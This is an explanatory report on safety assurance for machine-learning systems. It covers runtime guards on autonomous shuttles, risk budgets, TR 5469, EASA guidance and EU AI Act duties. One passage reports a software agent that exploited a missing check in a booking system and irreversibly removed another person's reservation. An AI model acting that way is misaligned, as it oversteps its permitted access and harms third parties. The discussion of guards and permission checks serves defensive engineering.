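Automatic emergency braking, like the shuttle's, is a compromise that needs no learned perception. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current systems gave some protection against rear-end collisions but none against sideways collisions at intersections. They also mention dozens of reports from San Francisco of robotaxis obstructing emergency responders, a hazard that emergency braking does not reduce.

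A last-second guard arguably need not know how the danger arose, because it can do little except brake or swerve. Engineers would still have to show that it always chooses correctly. A guard with learned perception could detect danger sooner and respond more gently, but engineers could not verify what it perceives.

### When the planner and the guard share a mistake

A guard that uses the planner's world model is affected by that model's mistakes. If the shuttle's network mistakes a pedestrian for part of a van, the guard looks for the nearest object in the lane, finds none and approves the plan. Its calculation is correct for the data it received, so even a mathematical proof of its code would not prevent this error. The guard can still catch bad plans that involve objects the model contains.

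Some perception systems check for errors by predicting what their sensors will report next. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that such a system could still be unable to detect white trucks against clouds. It would predict no truck, detect no truck and treat the match as confirmation.

Giving the guard its own perception helps, but its model of the surroundings will sometimes differ from the main system's. If the guard brakes whenever either model contains an obstacle, it will brake for the false alarms of both. Merging the sensors' interpretations into one model can cause other errors, as in the 2018 Uber crash, where the software kept changing its classification of a pedestrian.

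*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) argues that perception components should output supporting evidence, an estimate of uncertainty and the conditions in which that estimate is reliable, along with a label such as "pedestrian". When those conditions did not hold, the component would output "unknown", and a guard could then slow the vehicle. This helps only if the estimated uncertainty rises when the network is wrong. *GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) warns that a learned model can be confidently wrong in conditions it has never encountered.

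### How far to trust the learned part

Bloomfield and Rushby call the two ends of their spectrum "dependability" and "trustworthiness". From the dependability perspective, safety should depend only on components that engineers understand almost completely, which means the guards and not the network. The safety argument then holds even for network errors that nobody anticipated. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) also recommended guards to reduce the trust needed in learned components. The main weakness of this position is that a simple guard recognises few hazards and often responds abruptly.

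From the trustworthiness perspective, engineers should gather evidence for the network itself, using a process such as AMLAS. The case for this is strongest on public roads, where a vehicle must recognise most hazards before it can avoid them.

Bloomfield and Rushby consider this good practice but not yet an adequate basis for assurance. Some methods can guarantee that a network's answer will not change when an image changes slightly, but they have worked only for relatively simple systems, and a stable answer can still be wrong. Bloomfield and colleagues suspected that some vision algorithms could never be verified against the properties that matter for safety, but were more hopeful about networks that plan.

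Much of this disagreement disappears once the application is known. For an aircraft inside a geofence, most of the safety argument can be based on a guard. On a public road, no guard covers enough of the hazards without learned perception, so engineers need evidence about that perception.

### Control, limitation and shutdown

A nuclear plant has control, limitation and shutdown systems that act in turn, and only the shutdown system has to guarantee the safety target. Bloomfield and Rushby apply the same idea to a self-driving car. A learned system drives, a second learned system of a different design only detects danger, and a conventional emergency brake acts last. If the main system classified an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepared to drive over it, the emergency brake, which cannot recognise boxes, would stop the car hard at the last moment. The second learned system might also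 fail to identify the object, but it could detect it earlier than the brake and change lanes.

This arrangement requires only modest evidence about the middle layer. If the shuttle's emergency brake would otherwise operate once a day, a middle layer that handles nine cases in ten reduces this to once every ten days. The safety case needs evidence that passengers and following traffic can tolerate that rate, but not that the middle layer never fails.

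Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest several conventional guards for different conditions, such as radar with braking in dense traffic and longer-range cameras with speed control on highways. Another component would then have to detect which conditions apply, and it would need strong assurance too.

The comparison with nuclear power is limited, however. Engineers design a reactor to be shut down safely, although this can also require expert operators. By contrast, a car that stops in a highway lane to avoid one collision may cause another.

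### Tests of guarded driving

Bansal and colleagues built a guard that uses no machine learning and brakes if the learned system has missed an obstacle on a collision course. It uses geometry to distinguish laser reflections off obstacles from those off the ground, and does not try to identify the obstacles. The researchers used the spacing of the laser beams to calculate how tall an object must be for the guard to detect it at a given distance.

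They tested the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes recorded by the driverless-car company Waymo, which contained 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a collision risk. Automatic scoring flagged 163 possible misses. The researchers inspected these by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels and 10 to a vehicle that the software had split in two, so they counted no misses. With 7,565 independent tests, that result would show with 99% confidence that the miss rate is at most about one in 1,600, but the evidence here is weaker because the same vehicle can appear in many consecutive frames.

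They then ran 2,400 simulations of a car approaching a stationary vehicle. In a third of them, they removed the vehicle from the learned system's output. The highest speed at which the guard could guarantee a stop followed from the stopping-distance equation:

*v* = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*

This gave a speed limit of 17.7 metres a second, or about 64 km/h, which implies that detection of a car's rear is guaranteed only within about 21 metres. The guarded car did as well below that limit as one that braked from the start of the run, but it crashed more often above it. The researchers assumed a delay of 0.01 seconds, but their longest measured computing times add up to almost 0.05 seconds, which would lower the limit by about 0.3 metres a second. Brief false alarms caused some extra braking but slowed the car only a little in the scenario they examined.

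The guard responds only to obstacles that the learned system has missed. If a deer jumps into the road and the learned system detects it, the guard releases the brakes, even if the car then hits the deer. Avoiding the deer may cause a worse collision with other vehicles, and the guard cannot determine whether it would.

A guard that does not know where the lanes are will also brake for obstacles that the car would have passed safely. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, let the guard use the learned system's lane detection. It braked for obstacles in the car's own lane but only released the accelerator for those in the next lane. To simulate missed obstacles, the researchers recorded the learned system's driving on an empty road and replayed it with an obstacle present. They ran each combination ten times:

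| Design | Obstacle in own lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| With the earlier guard | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| With the guard that used lanes | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The lane information reduced unnecessary stops from nine in ten runs, a rate that would make a vehicle almost unusable, to three. Completed routes took about 15 seconds with either guard and 10.5 seconds without one. In a separate simulation, the guard sent the obstacle's position to the planner and let it propose a new path before braking. The car completed 29 of 39 runs, succeeding when the planner started to change lanes early enough.

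Ten runs without a collision are weak statistical evidence, since a car that crashed in a third of such runs would still pass ten in a row about 2% of the time. The proof behind the design is stronger evidence. The proof allows the guard to use lane detection because neither the lane detector nor the obstacle detector uses the other's output. But one network produced both outputs from the same camera and lidar data, so a bad input might corrupt both. The guard could then place an obstacle in the wrong lane and fail to brake. Bansal and colleagues accept that their design can be riskier than the earlier guard when both detectors fail, and exclude this case from the guarantee.

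*Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) lists other things that a safety case has to examine because a guard and the main controller may share them, including power, processors, communications, timing and memory.

### Permission checks for software agents

A software agent is a learned model that carries out tasks by operating other programs. Conventional software can guard it by restricting it to a list of permitted actions. In GURU, a system from the American company MSBAI, learned components propose actions, and a conventional rules engine checks each consequential action against fixed limits and can veto it. Validated software, such as a physics simulator, then confirms the result, and a person can override the system.

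Grosvenor and colleagues tested the system on airflow simulations for 100 unfamiliar aircraft shapes, with one attempt at each. The share of simulations that converged on a stable result rose from under 1% to 74%. The rules accounted for 13 percentage points of the system's success in capturing the thin layer of air next to the aircraft's surface. These figures don't measure how many harmful actions the rules would stop.

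Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe an Australian who asked an agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system lacked a basic check on who was cancelling a reservation, and removed the person at the front of the queue. The user asked it to reverse this, but it could not.

A conventional check that the reservation belonged to the requester would have prevented this and, like a geofence, needs no machine learning. Deciding whether a permitted action is sensible is harder. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a gate for changes that agents want to make to cloud computing systems. Conventional code can enforce the gate's approval procedure, but the judgement of what a change would do remains probabilistic.

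Some actions cannot be undone, so the guard has to check them before the agent takes them. In Lu and Bengio's design, the software around an agent can permit an action, restrict it, request another plan, refer the decision to a person or switch to a safe fallback.

### When a person is the fallback

A moving vehicle cannot wait for a person's decision, as an agent often can. The stopping-distance equation gives the warning distance a human supervisor needs. If she and the video link together take two seconds, the shuttle has to alert her at least 19 metres before an obstacle. If she needs ten seconds to understand the situation and respond, the distance rises to 75 metres. Experiments can measure how long people take, but the designers have to make sure the shuttle alerts her early enough.

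They also have to provide working controls. The F-16 student's instructor, watching from another aircraft, knew what the student should do and radioed "recover" three times, but had no way to control the student's aircraft.

Designers can gain time by making the system safe first and involving a person afterwards. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that inspects a nuclear store. The robot slows down when radiation passes one threshold, and at a higher one it stops and waits for someone to retrieve it. In both states it ignores its operator to prevent an unsafe override. The design was checked in mathematical models, not in a field trial. Stopping leaves the robot where radiation is high, so the designers also need a safe way to recover it. The operator also could not override a stop caused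 by a faulty sensor.

### Outside the tested conditions

A proof can cover situations that nobody has tested, as long as its assumptions hold. The stopping-distance guarantee applies to untested combinations of speed and distance, but not to an obstacle moving towards the car or to a failed lidar. It also covers only the hazard that the engineers specified. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), driving guards mostly check for immediate dangers such as collisions, rather than whether a vehicle can complete its journey. For example, a shuttle could avoid every obstacle but then run out of power and block an ambulance entrance.

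Assumptions can also stop being true during a journey. Suppose the shuttle moves from dry asphalt onto spilled diesel, which cuts its deceleration from 5 to 2 metres per second squared. It now needs about 14 metres to stop, but its guard still triggers just over 8 metres from a stationary pedestrian, so the shuttle hits them at about 17 km/h. The guard has met its specification, and the dry-road tests remain valid. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) include separate guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour in their templates for safety arguments. The shuttle's environmental guard would have to detect the loss of grip early enough to slow the vehicle before anyone stepped out.

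## How safety cases and technical standards divide risk between the layers

The shuttle's guard can stop it in time only on a dry road, so the guard's engineers write "dry road" into their part of the safety case as an assumption. The operator then has to keep that assumption true by suspending the service when it rains, and someone has to notice the rain. The other layers also rely on assumptions that other people have to keep true. The perception network's test results hold only if the lenses are clean, so the depot has to clean them. The supervisor's reaction time depends on prompt video, so the designers have to make the shuttle slow down whenever the link lags. If nobody takes on one of these duties, the safety case has a gap that testing each layer separately won't reveal.

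Engineers divide both duties and risk between the layers. They usually start from functional safety, the branch of engineering concerned with protective functions such as emergency braking. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) summarise its method in a technical report, TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces in full. Engineers assess the risk, reduce it, and repeat until it is tolerable. They should first try to remove the hazard through design, for example by fencing off the road, then add guards and protective devices, and lastly provide information for users. They then decide how much of the remaining risk each protective layer must handle.

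### A risk budget for the shuttle

Suppose the operator and the regulator agree on a target of at most one harmful collision in 10 million hours of driving. This figure and the ones that follow are illustrative. A planner error here means a plan that would end in a harmful collision if nothing intervened, whether the fault lies in the planning network or in the perception it relies on. Then:

harmful collisions per hour = planner errors per hour × share the guard misses × share of those the supervisor misses

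If the planner errs once in 1,000 hours and the guard misses 1 error in 100, one error reaches the supervisor every 100,000 hours. To meet a target of one uncaught error per 10 million hours, the supervisor must catch 99 in 100 of these. If the planner errs once in 10,000 hours instead, the supervisor needs to catch only 9 in 10.

| Planner errs once in | Guard misses | One error reaches the supervisor every | She must catch |
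|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 1 in 100 | 100,000 hours | 99 in 100 |
| 10,000 hours | 1 in 100 | 1 million hours | 9 in 10 |
| 10,000 hours | 5 in 100 | 200,000 hours | 98 in 100 |

The bottom row accounts for retraining that makes the guard less effective, as in Terrosi and colleagues' simulations. The planner is ten times better, but the supervisor still has to catch 98 in 100.

Each figure must be conditional on the earlier layers having failed, so the guard's miss rate has to come from errors that this planner makes, and the supervisor's from errors that the guard has missed. Suppose that in drills the supervisor catches 99.9% of the errors that the guard would also catch, but only half of those it would miss, such as a child running into the side of the vehicle. In service, only the errors that the guard misses depend on her. She lets half of those through, so a harmful collision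 happens once in 200,000 hours, 50 times as often as the target allows. Yet her catch rate in drills over all planner errors is 99.4%, which looks better than the budget requires.

Some errors, such as missing the man who steps out 15 metres ahead, leave the supervisor no time to act. If more than 1 in 100 of the errors that reach her are like this, she cannot catch 99 in 100 however alert she is. The engineers therefore need a separate risk budget for fast hazards, which assumes that she catches none of them. If the guard misses 1 in 100 of these errors, the planner can make one only once in 100,000 hours, and even that rate would use up the whole target. The engineers must also allow for collisions that the guard causes by braking wrongly. If they reserve half the target for those, the supervisor must catch 99.5 in 100 of the errors that reach her, instead of 99.

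Evidence for the supervisor's figure would have to come from drills, because real cases are too rare. With ten shuttles each running 3,000 hours a year, she would see a real case about once in three years, or once in 33 years with the better planner. To show with 99% confidence that she catches 99 in 100, she would need to pass about 460 independent drills without a miss. Showing 9 in 10 with the same confidence would take 44. Experiments would be needed to find out whether people can reach 99 in 100 at all.

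### From the budget to the network

Developers cannot train or test a network directly against a rate per hour. AMLAS, the University of York's method for the "Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems", gives them a route from the system's safety requirements to evidence about the network. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, divide it into six stages, each of which produces part of the safety case:

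1. Developers set the scope. They record the safety requirements that the system places on the component, its role, its surroundings and the hazards it could contribute to.
2. They translate the system's requirements into ones that suit a learned component, such as detecting 999 of every 1,000 pedestrians at 30 metres, and argue that the two sets are equivalent.
3. They set requirements for the data that they will use to train, validate and test the model.
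4. They train candidate models and justify how they did it.
5. They verify the chosen model on inputs that were not in the training data.
6. They install it and check that the whole system still meets its original safety requirements.

Stage 2 requires knowing about the road as well as the network. Suppose the shuttle meets one pedestrian an hour whom it would hit if it did not slow down. A network that misses 1 in 1,000 of them would cause one planner error every 1,000 hours, which fits the budget. On a shopping street with ten such pedestrians an hour, the same network would cause one every 100 hours. Paterson and colleagues distinguish safety from performance because a safety claim holds only for a particular system in a particular setting.

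One example is a road-sign detector, which draws a box around each object in a video frame and then labels it. If it misses a stop sign, the car may enter a junction at speed. Reading a sign correctly but putting it in the wrong place can be just as bad, because a car might obey a sign meant only for vehicles leaving the motorway and stop abruptly in fast traffic. A single accuracy score would hide the difference between these errors, so developers need separate requirements for position and label.

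The stages form a loop. If verification shows that the shuttle's network often misses people at dusk, developers can go back to stage 2, tighten the requirement for poor light, and collect more evening video in stage 3. AMLAS organises this work but does not reduce the testing needed. A claim of at most 1 miss in 1,000 still needs about 4,600 test pedestrians without a miss, and a separate claim about dusk would need its own 4,600. Paterson and colleagues limit the method mainly to components that learn from labelled examples before they enter service, and did not design it for large language models.

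### How the BIG Argument joins the parts

A safety case for the shuttle also has to cover the guard, the supervisor and the people who share the road with it. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, propose a structure that connects these. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded, and the structure has four linked parts:

- An ethics argument weighs safety against other values, such as privacy and fairness, and explains why those affected could accept the trade-offs.
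- A system argument covers the hazards of the whole vehicle or service and the controls against them, including guards, redundancy and human oversight.
- A model argument, built with AMLAS, covers each component that developers trained for a specific task.
- A separate model argument covers any general-purpose model, such as a large language model, with evidence from evaluations, audits and attempts to make it misbehave.

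Human oversight is part of the system argument, so the claim that the supervisor catches 99 in 100 needs its own evidence. The network's developers cannot assume it.

Claims in one part of a safety case can change another part. Habli and colleagues describe a learned system that recommends treatment for sepsis in intensive care. Doctors identify the hazard that the system might recommend a drug that raises blood pressure for a patient whose pressure is already high. Developers then penalise the model for this during training. The safety case should record the link so that a reviewer can trace the training penalty back to the hazard.

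The ethics argument can expose problems that don't show up in the shuttle's budget. Suppose wheelchair users make up 1% of pedestrians, and the network misses 5% of them but only 0.05% of everyone else. Its average miss rate is just under 1 in 1,000, so it meets the requirement, yet it is 100 times as likely to miss a wheelchair user. Meeting the collision target does not establish whether this difference is acceptable.

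Habli and colleagues also criticise recent safety cases for the most advanced general-purpose models because they concentrate almost exclusively on large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons, and leave out the products that people build with the models. Suppose the shuttle's operator installed a general-purpose model to describe the video to the supervisor. The maker's tests for dangerous capabilities would be poor evidence that the model notices a fallen cyclist, so the system argument would have to include evidence of this from the hospital road.

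### When no recognised method exists

AMLAS and the BIG Argument tell engineers how to argue for a learned component. TR 5469 addresses whether they can make such an argument at all. It sorts uses of AI into six levels according to their effect on safety functions:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example on the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system that can decide automatically | A guard with learned perception |
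| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but makes no automatic decisions | A network that diagnoses worn brakes |
| B1 | Used only to develop a function that can decide automatically | A coding assistant that helps to write the guard |
| B2 | Used only to develop a function that cannot | A coding assistant that helps to write the brake-wear display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | The driving networks, whose errors make the guard act |
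| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | A network that predicts passenger numbers |

The driving networks fit level C only for hazards that the guard protects against. The guard cannot detect a child who runs into the vehicle's side, so for that hazard the networks perform the safety function themselves and belong in level A1.

TR 5469 also has three technology classes. Existing functional safety standards are enough for class I. Class II requires additional methods to achieve the necessary risk reduction, and engineers can identify them. For class III, engineers cannot identify methods that would achieve it. One component may contain elements of different classes. For example, the ordinary library code that runs a neural network can be class I, while the trained model is more likely to be class II or III.

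The level and class together determine what engineers can do. At level D, the usual methods of reducing risk are enough for any class, because strict separation prevents the AI from affecting safety. At every other level, engineers working with class II technology have to assemble a suitable set of extra requirements. TR 5469 reports that no suitable set of properties and methods was known for class III technology at levels A1 to C. It also restricts those levels to models that finish learning before use.

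If the planner is class III, engineers have no recognised way to support the claim in the shuttle's budget that the planner errs only once in 1,000 hours, even though it has a guard. They would have to move the planner to level D, which may be possible for an aircraft inside a geofence but not for a shuttle on a public road.

Much therefore depends on whether a perception network is class II or class III, and TR 5469 leaves engineers to judge whether the extra methods are good enough. The York researchers, who developed the AMLAS process for such networks, would presumably choose class II, while Bloomfield and Rushby, who doubt that such processes are enough, might well choose class III.

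A successor, TS 22440, is in preparation, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. The requirements would be a considerable change, because TR 5469 only describes methods and risks. ISO and IEC registered them as a new project in May 2024, according to the catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1*. The scope of the guidance again includes conventional safety functions around an AI system, according to the *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body. The comment period on a committee draft of the examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April 2026.

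### Authority and assurance in aviation

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) sorts AI into four levels by how much authority people give it. At level 0, AI processes information in the background, with no link to a decision. At level 1, it assists a person, for example by suggesting a radio frequency that the pilot can accept or change. At level 2, it can decide and act, but a person watches it and can override it at any time. For example, a pilot might let it continue an automatic landing or might abandon the approach. At level 3, it has full authority, and either a person supervises it remotely or nobody does.

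The second issue of EASA's concept paper on machine learning (March 2024) gives the example of an operator who remotely supervises a fleet of drones and ends one drone's flight after an alert. The shuttle's supervisor has a similar role, although EASA's rules do not apply to buses.

The concept paper has four building blocks. Applicants must always complete the first, a *trustworthiness analysis* of the system's purpose, safety, security and ethics. *AI assurance* covers evidence about the learned component, explanations for engineers and investigators, and recorded data. *Human factors* covers how people and the system share tasks and information. *Safety risk mitigation* deals with the risk that remains because nobody can fully explain or verify the model. Applicants can adjust the depth of the other three blocks to suit the specific AI application.

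AI assurance needs new methods because some established ones do not work on neural networks. Testers of conventional aircraft software measure how much of the code their tests have run. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input activates all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. EASA instead asks for evidence that the data represent the operating conditions, that the model works on data not used in training, and that it still works under small disturbances.

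This evidence applies only within the component's operational design domain. EASA therefore expects applicants to detect inputs from outside it and to keep the system safe when they occur. Detection may be simple for a few sensor readings but is much harder for video. Applicants also have to define the domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), for example, derives the domain of a collision-avoidance system's learned component from the operating conditions of the whole system.

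### What mitigation can make up for

Suppose developers cannot explain why a network sometimes misses people who carry ladders. Under EASA's approach, they can accept that this part of AI assurance is incomplete and add a safety risk mitigation. They could monitor the network's output and switch to a conventional backup when it looks wrong, or let the user turn the function off. The need for mitigation grows with the AI's authority and the importance of its task. The safety assessment also covers the mitigation and may require it to be independent of the network.

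Mitigation can compensate only for gaps in explainability and in the evidence about learning. Applicants cannot use a guard to make up for an incomplete hazard analysis, weak security or a missing ethics assessment.

EASA also limits how much a guard can achieve. Aviation engineers give each item an assurance level, from A for the most critical to E for those with no effect on safety, and the level determines how rigorously they develop it. In conventional designs, they can sometimes lower an item's level if independent items protect against its failure. The 2024 concept paper rules this out for items within a learned component. Initially, under the same paper, EASA will not accept learned components at level A or B, and it will accept models trained without labelled examples only at level D.

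The shuttle's budget, by contrast, allows a worse planner if the guard is better. Under EASA's rules, a guard can cover a gap that developers find after serious attempts at assurance, but it cannot justify aiming for less assurance from the start. This cautious approach gives a very good guard less credit than the arithmetic suggests, but it protects against the mistake of multiplying failure rates that are not independent.

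In conventional aviation assessments, engineers estimate failure probabilities for hardware but rely on rigorous development for software. For learned components, EASA wants performance measurements from which assessors can estimate the probability of each relevant type of failure. An assessment might therefore contain a measured error rate for a network but no failure rate for its guard's code. In the shuttle's budget, the guard's 1 in 100 would then cover only physical limits, such as the radar's field of view, and the engineers would have to address coding errors separately.

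### Rules that are still drafts

The 2024 concept paper is guidance, not law. EASA published its first formal proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. It contains detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025), a trade-press report, noted that the proposal covered systems that learn from data and that EASA planned a second proposal for 2026.

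On 3 June 2026 EASA released Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper. According to EASA (2026), it adds level 3 as well as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from explicit knowledge. Comments closed on 12 August.

The industry's own standard for aircraft systems that contain machine learning is behind schedule. A joint committee of EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, and the American-based SAE International has been working on it since 2019. The standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, covers how these systems are developed and assured. EUROCAE released a draft for comment in August 2025, and slides from the two bodies that month, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave June 2026 as the publication target. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, now with a target of 31 December 2026.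 A report on human factors has the same target date, and reports on reinforcement learning and use cases should follow in June 2027.

For a road vehicle like the shuttle, the closest equivalent is ISO/PAS 8800:2024, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*. *Characterisation of AI*, from Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, lists it alongside TR 5469. ISO/PAS 8800 supplements two older standards: ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions in vehicle electronics, and ISO 21448, which covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system performs inadequately, such as when low sun dazzles a camera. ISO/PAS 8800 concerns AI inside the vehicle, so the shuttle's operator would need another basis for its claims about a supervisor in a control room.

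### How much credit a supervisor earns

In the shuttle's risk budget, a supervisor who catches 99 in 100 failures reduces the risk a hundredfold. The standards treat human supervision differently from this budget and from one another.

ISO 26262 comes closest to quantifying how far people can be relied on to reduce risk. Engineers using it rate each hazard by its severity, how often the situation arises, and whether drivers or others involved could avoid the harm. For a life-threatening hazard in a common situation, the required integrity level falls from D, the strictest, to C if at least 90% of drivers could avoid harm, and to B if at least 99% could. These percentages describe drivers, most of them inside the vehicle and already driving it, so they don't measure how reliably one person watching several screens could avoid harm.

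The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has given credit for human oversight based on what the AI is used for. Collins Aerospace, an avionics company, used a small neural network to recommend cruising altitudes to pilots. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that it counted as level D, a low level of criticality, because it only gave advice and a pilot was always in the loop. The FAA then agreed what evidence would be acceptable. Credit seems reasonable here because a pilot has time to reject a poor altitude, whereas the shuttle's supervisor, who is also in the loop, may have only two seconds to react.

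EASA sets applicants different objectives depending on how much authority a person keeps, and a user's ability to switch the AI off can count as mitigation. But the presence of a person does not lift EASA's initial ban on learned components at the two highest levels. In its 2026 conference paper, EASA says that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself, and that authorities should ask whether the person's role is realistic in abnormal conditions. However, it also says that a tool used on the ground may need no formal qualification if someone or something independently verifies all its output.

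TR 5469 does not exempt class III technology just because a person makes the decisions. A network that only advises still belongs in level A2 if it is part of a safety-related system, and no recognised method exists for class III technology at that level either.

Proposed Issue 03 may take European aviation in another direction. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial essay on the document, describes two forms of oversight for level 3. In "remote oversight", a person steps in only after an alert. In "delegated oversight", an independent system monitors in place of a person. The essay also describes a new kind of credit that could let EASA lower an AI system's required assurance level by one step if the system makes operations demonstrably safer overall, though never for the most catastrophic failures.

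In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues that people must remain the only decision-makers. For assurance purposes, though, oversight delegated to an automated system would be another guard. Engineers could test it thousands of times, which they cannot do with a person, but they would also have to show that it does not fail on the same inputs as the system it monitors.

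Credit for supervision is easiest to justify when it is based on the supervisor's task rather than her job title. The engineers would need to show how much warning she gets, what she can do in response, and how often she successfully handles errors that the other layers have missed. The schemes' broad categories, such as "pilot in the loop" or "level 2", don't establish any of this.

### Agreement among experts

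A standard records what experts could agree on rather than measured safety. TR 5469 defines tolerable risk as a level that people accept in a particular context, given the current state of the art. EASA excluded the two highest assurance levels because it had little operational experience and some methods of showing compliance did not yet exist. It did not base the boundary on accident rates, and has promised to revisit it. EASA was making a forecast when it wrote of NPA 2025-07, as quoted by AIN, that the new framework "should significantly reduce the operational safety risks" of high-risk AI.

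Agreement is still useful because it gives a small shuttle company access to experience it could not gather alone and gives reviewers a common set of questions. Experts can also agree to be careful where data are scarce, as EASA has done. But there is little direct evidence that safety cases work. British nuclear regulation has used them since 1965, and other industries adopted them after major accidents. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, acknowledge criticism that robust evidence of their effectiveness is lacking, and say that industries adopt them because they seem sensible. Preparing a safety case can also become mere paperwork, which is one reason for outside review.

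*CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) illustrates the difference between following a standard and having strong evidence, using invented audit records for a fleet of autonomous vehicles. The standard, ISO/IEC 42001, sets requirements for how an organisation manages its AI. An auditor checks whether the organisation meets them, but does not test whether its vehicles are safe. The researchers rated each record twice, once for conformity and once for the maturity of the practice behind it. To score well on maturity, an organisation had to document a practice, carry it out consistently, monitor it and improve it.

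In the invented fleet, 89.9% of the audit records conformed to the standard. Only 34.3% of those reached the researchers' high-assurance category, and the share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2% under other reasonable definitions. Because the records are made up, these percentages don't show how real companies perform. The maturity scores are also judgements about management practices, so a company could score well on both scales and still run a planner that errs ten times as often as its risk budget allows.

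## How law assigns responsibility for each layer

A safety case may depend on the shuttle's supervisor catching 99 in 100 of the errors that reach her, but that does not make anyone legally responsible if she catches only half. Some laws impose duties, such as training the supervisor, that regulators can enforce before anyone gets hurt. Others determine who faces prosecution or pays compensation after an accident.

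Usually a developer trains the learned component, an integrator builds it into a system, an operator uses the system, and a person supervises it. The EU's AI Act, Britain's law on self-driving vehicles and England's standards for health software divide duties among these parties differently.

### The EU AI Act

Most of the AI Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems and fall on two parties, providers and deployers. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal purposes. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, contains both definitions.

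Gaube and colleagues give the example of software that flags suspected bleeding on CT scans of the head. Suppose a company buys a trained network from a specialist developer, builds it into such a tool and sells the tool to the hospital on the shuttle's route. The company is the provider, the hospital is the deployer, and the radiologists who check the tool's output are its human overseers. The tool would normally be high-risk, because software of this kind usually needs an outside assessment as a medical device.

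Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the provider must design the tool so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can build in oversight measures, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or do both. For example, the tool might highlight the suspect area, and its instructions might tell the hospital to have a radiologist read every scan, flagged or not. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

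- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept its output even when it is wrong
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system in a safe state.

The provider has to make all of this possible, but Article 14 does not specify what share of errors overseers must catch. Its most specific rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can waive this for policing and border control if they consider it disproportionate. The second check helps less than it appears to if both people compare the same two blurred photographs, because they may make the same mistake.

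The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the hospital to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must also monitor the tool and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that using the tool as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must stop using the tool and tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay.

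A provider can therefore pass residual risk to a deployer through the instructions. If the instructions require a radiologist to read every scan, the hospital has to provide enough radiologists to do so. If that is unrealistic, the scans could get little real scrutiny even though both organisations' paperwork is in order. Neither article places a duty on the individual radiologist, whose obligations come from her employment, her profession and the general law of negligence.

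### When responsibility moves along the supply chain

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a company that has built nothing can still become a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes another system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in the original assessment and either affects the system's compliance or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed.

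If the hospital retrains the scan tool on its own patients' images, it remains a deployer as long as the company planned for the retraining and assessed it in advance. If the retraining was unplanned and affects compliance, the hospital becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties. This legal boundary is sensible because Terrosi and colleagues' simulations showed that retraining a network can weaken the guard around it.

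The original company must then help the new provider. Under amendments made in 2026, this help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The original company is exempt if it has clearly stated that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

The developer of the network has a smaller role. The developer and the provider must agree in writing on what information, technical access and other help the provider will receive. Suppliers of free, open-source tools and components are exempt, unless they are supplying a general-purpose AI model. When an AI system is a safety component of certain products, such as lifts, the product's manufacturer counts as the provider if the system carries the manufacturer's name.

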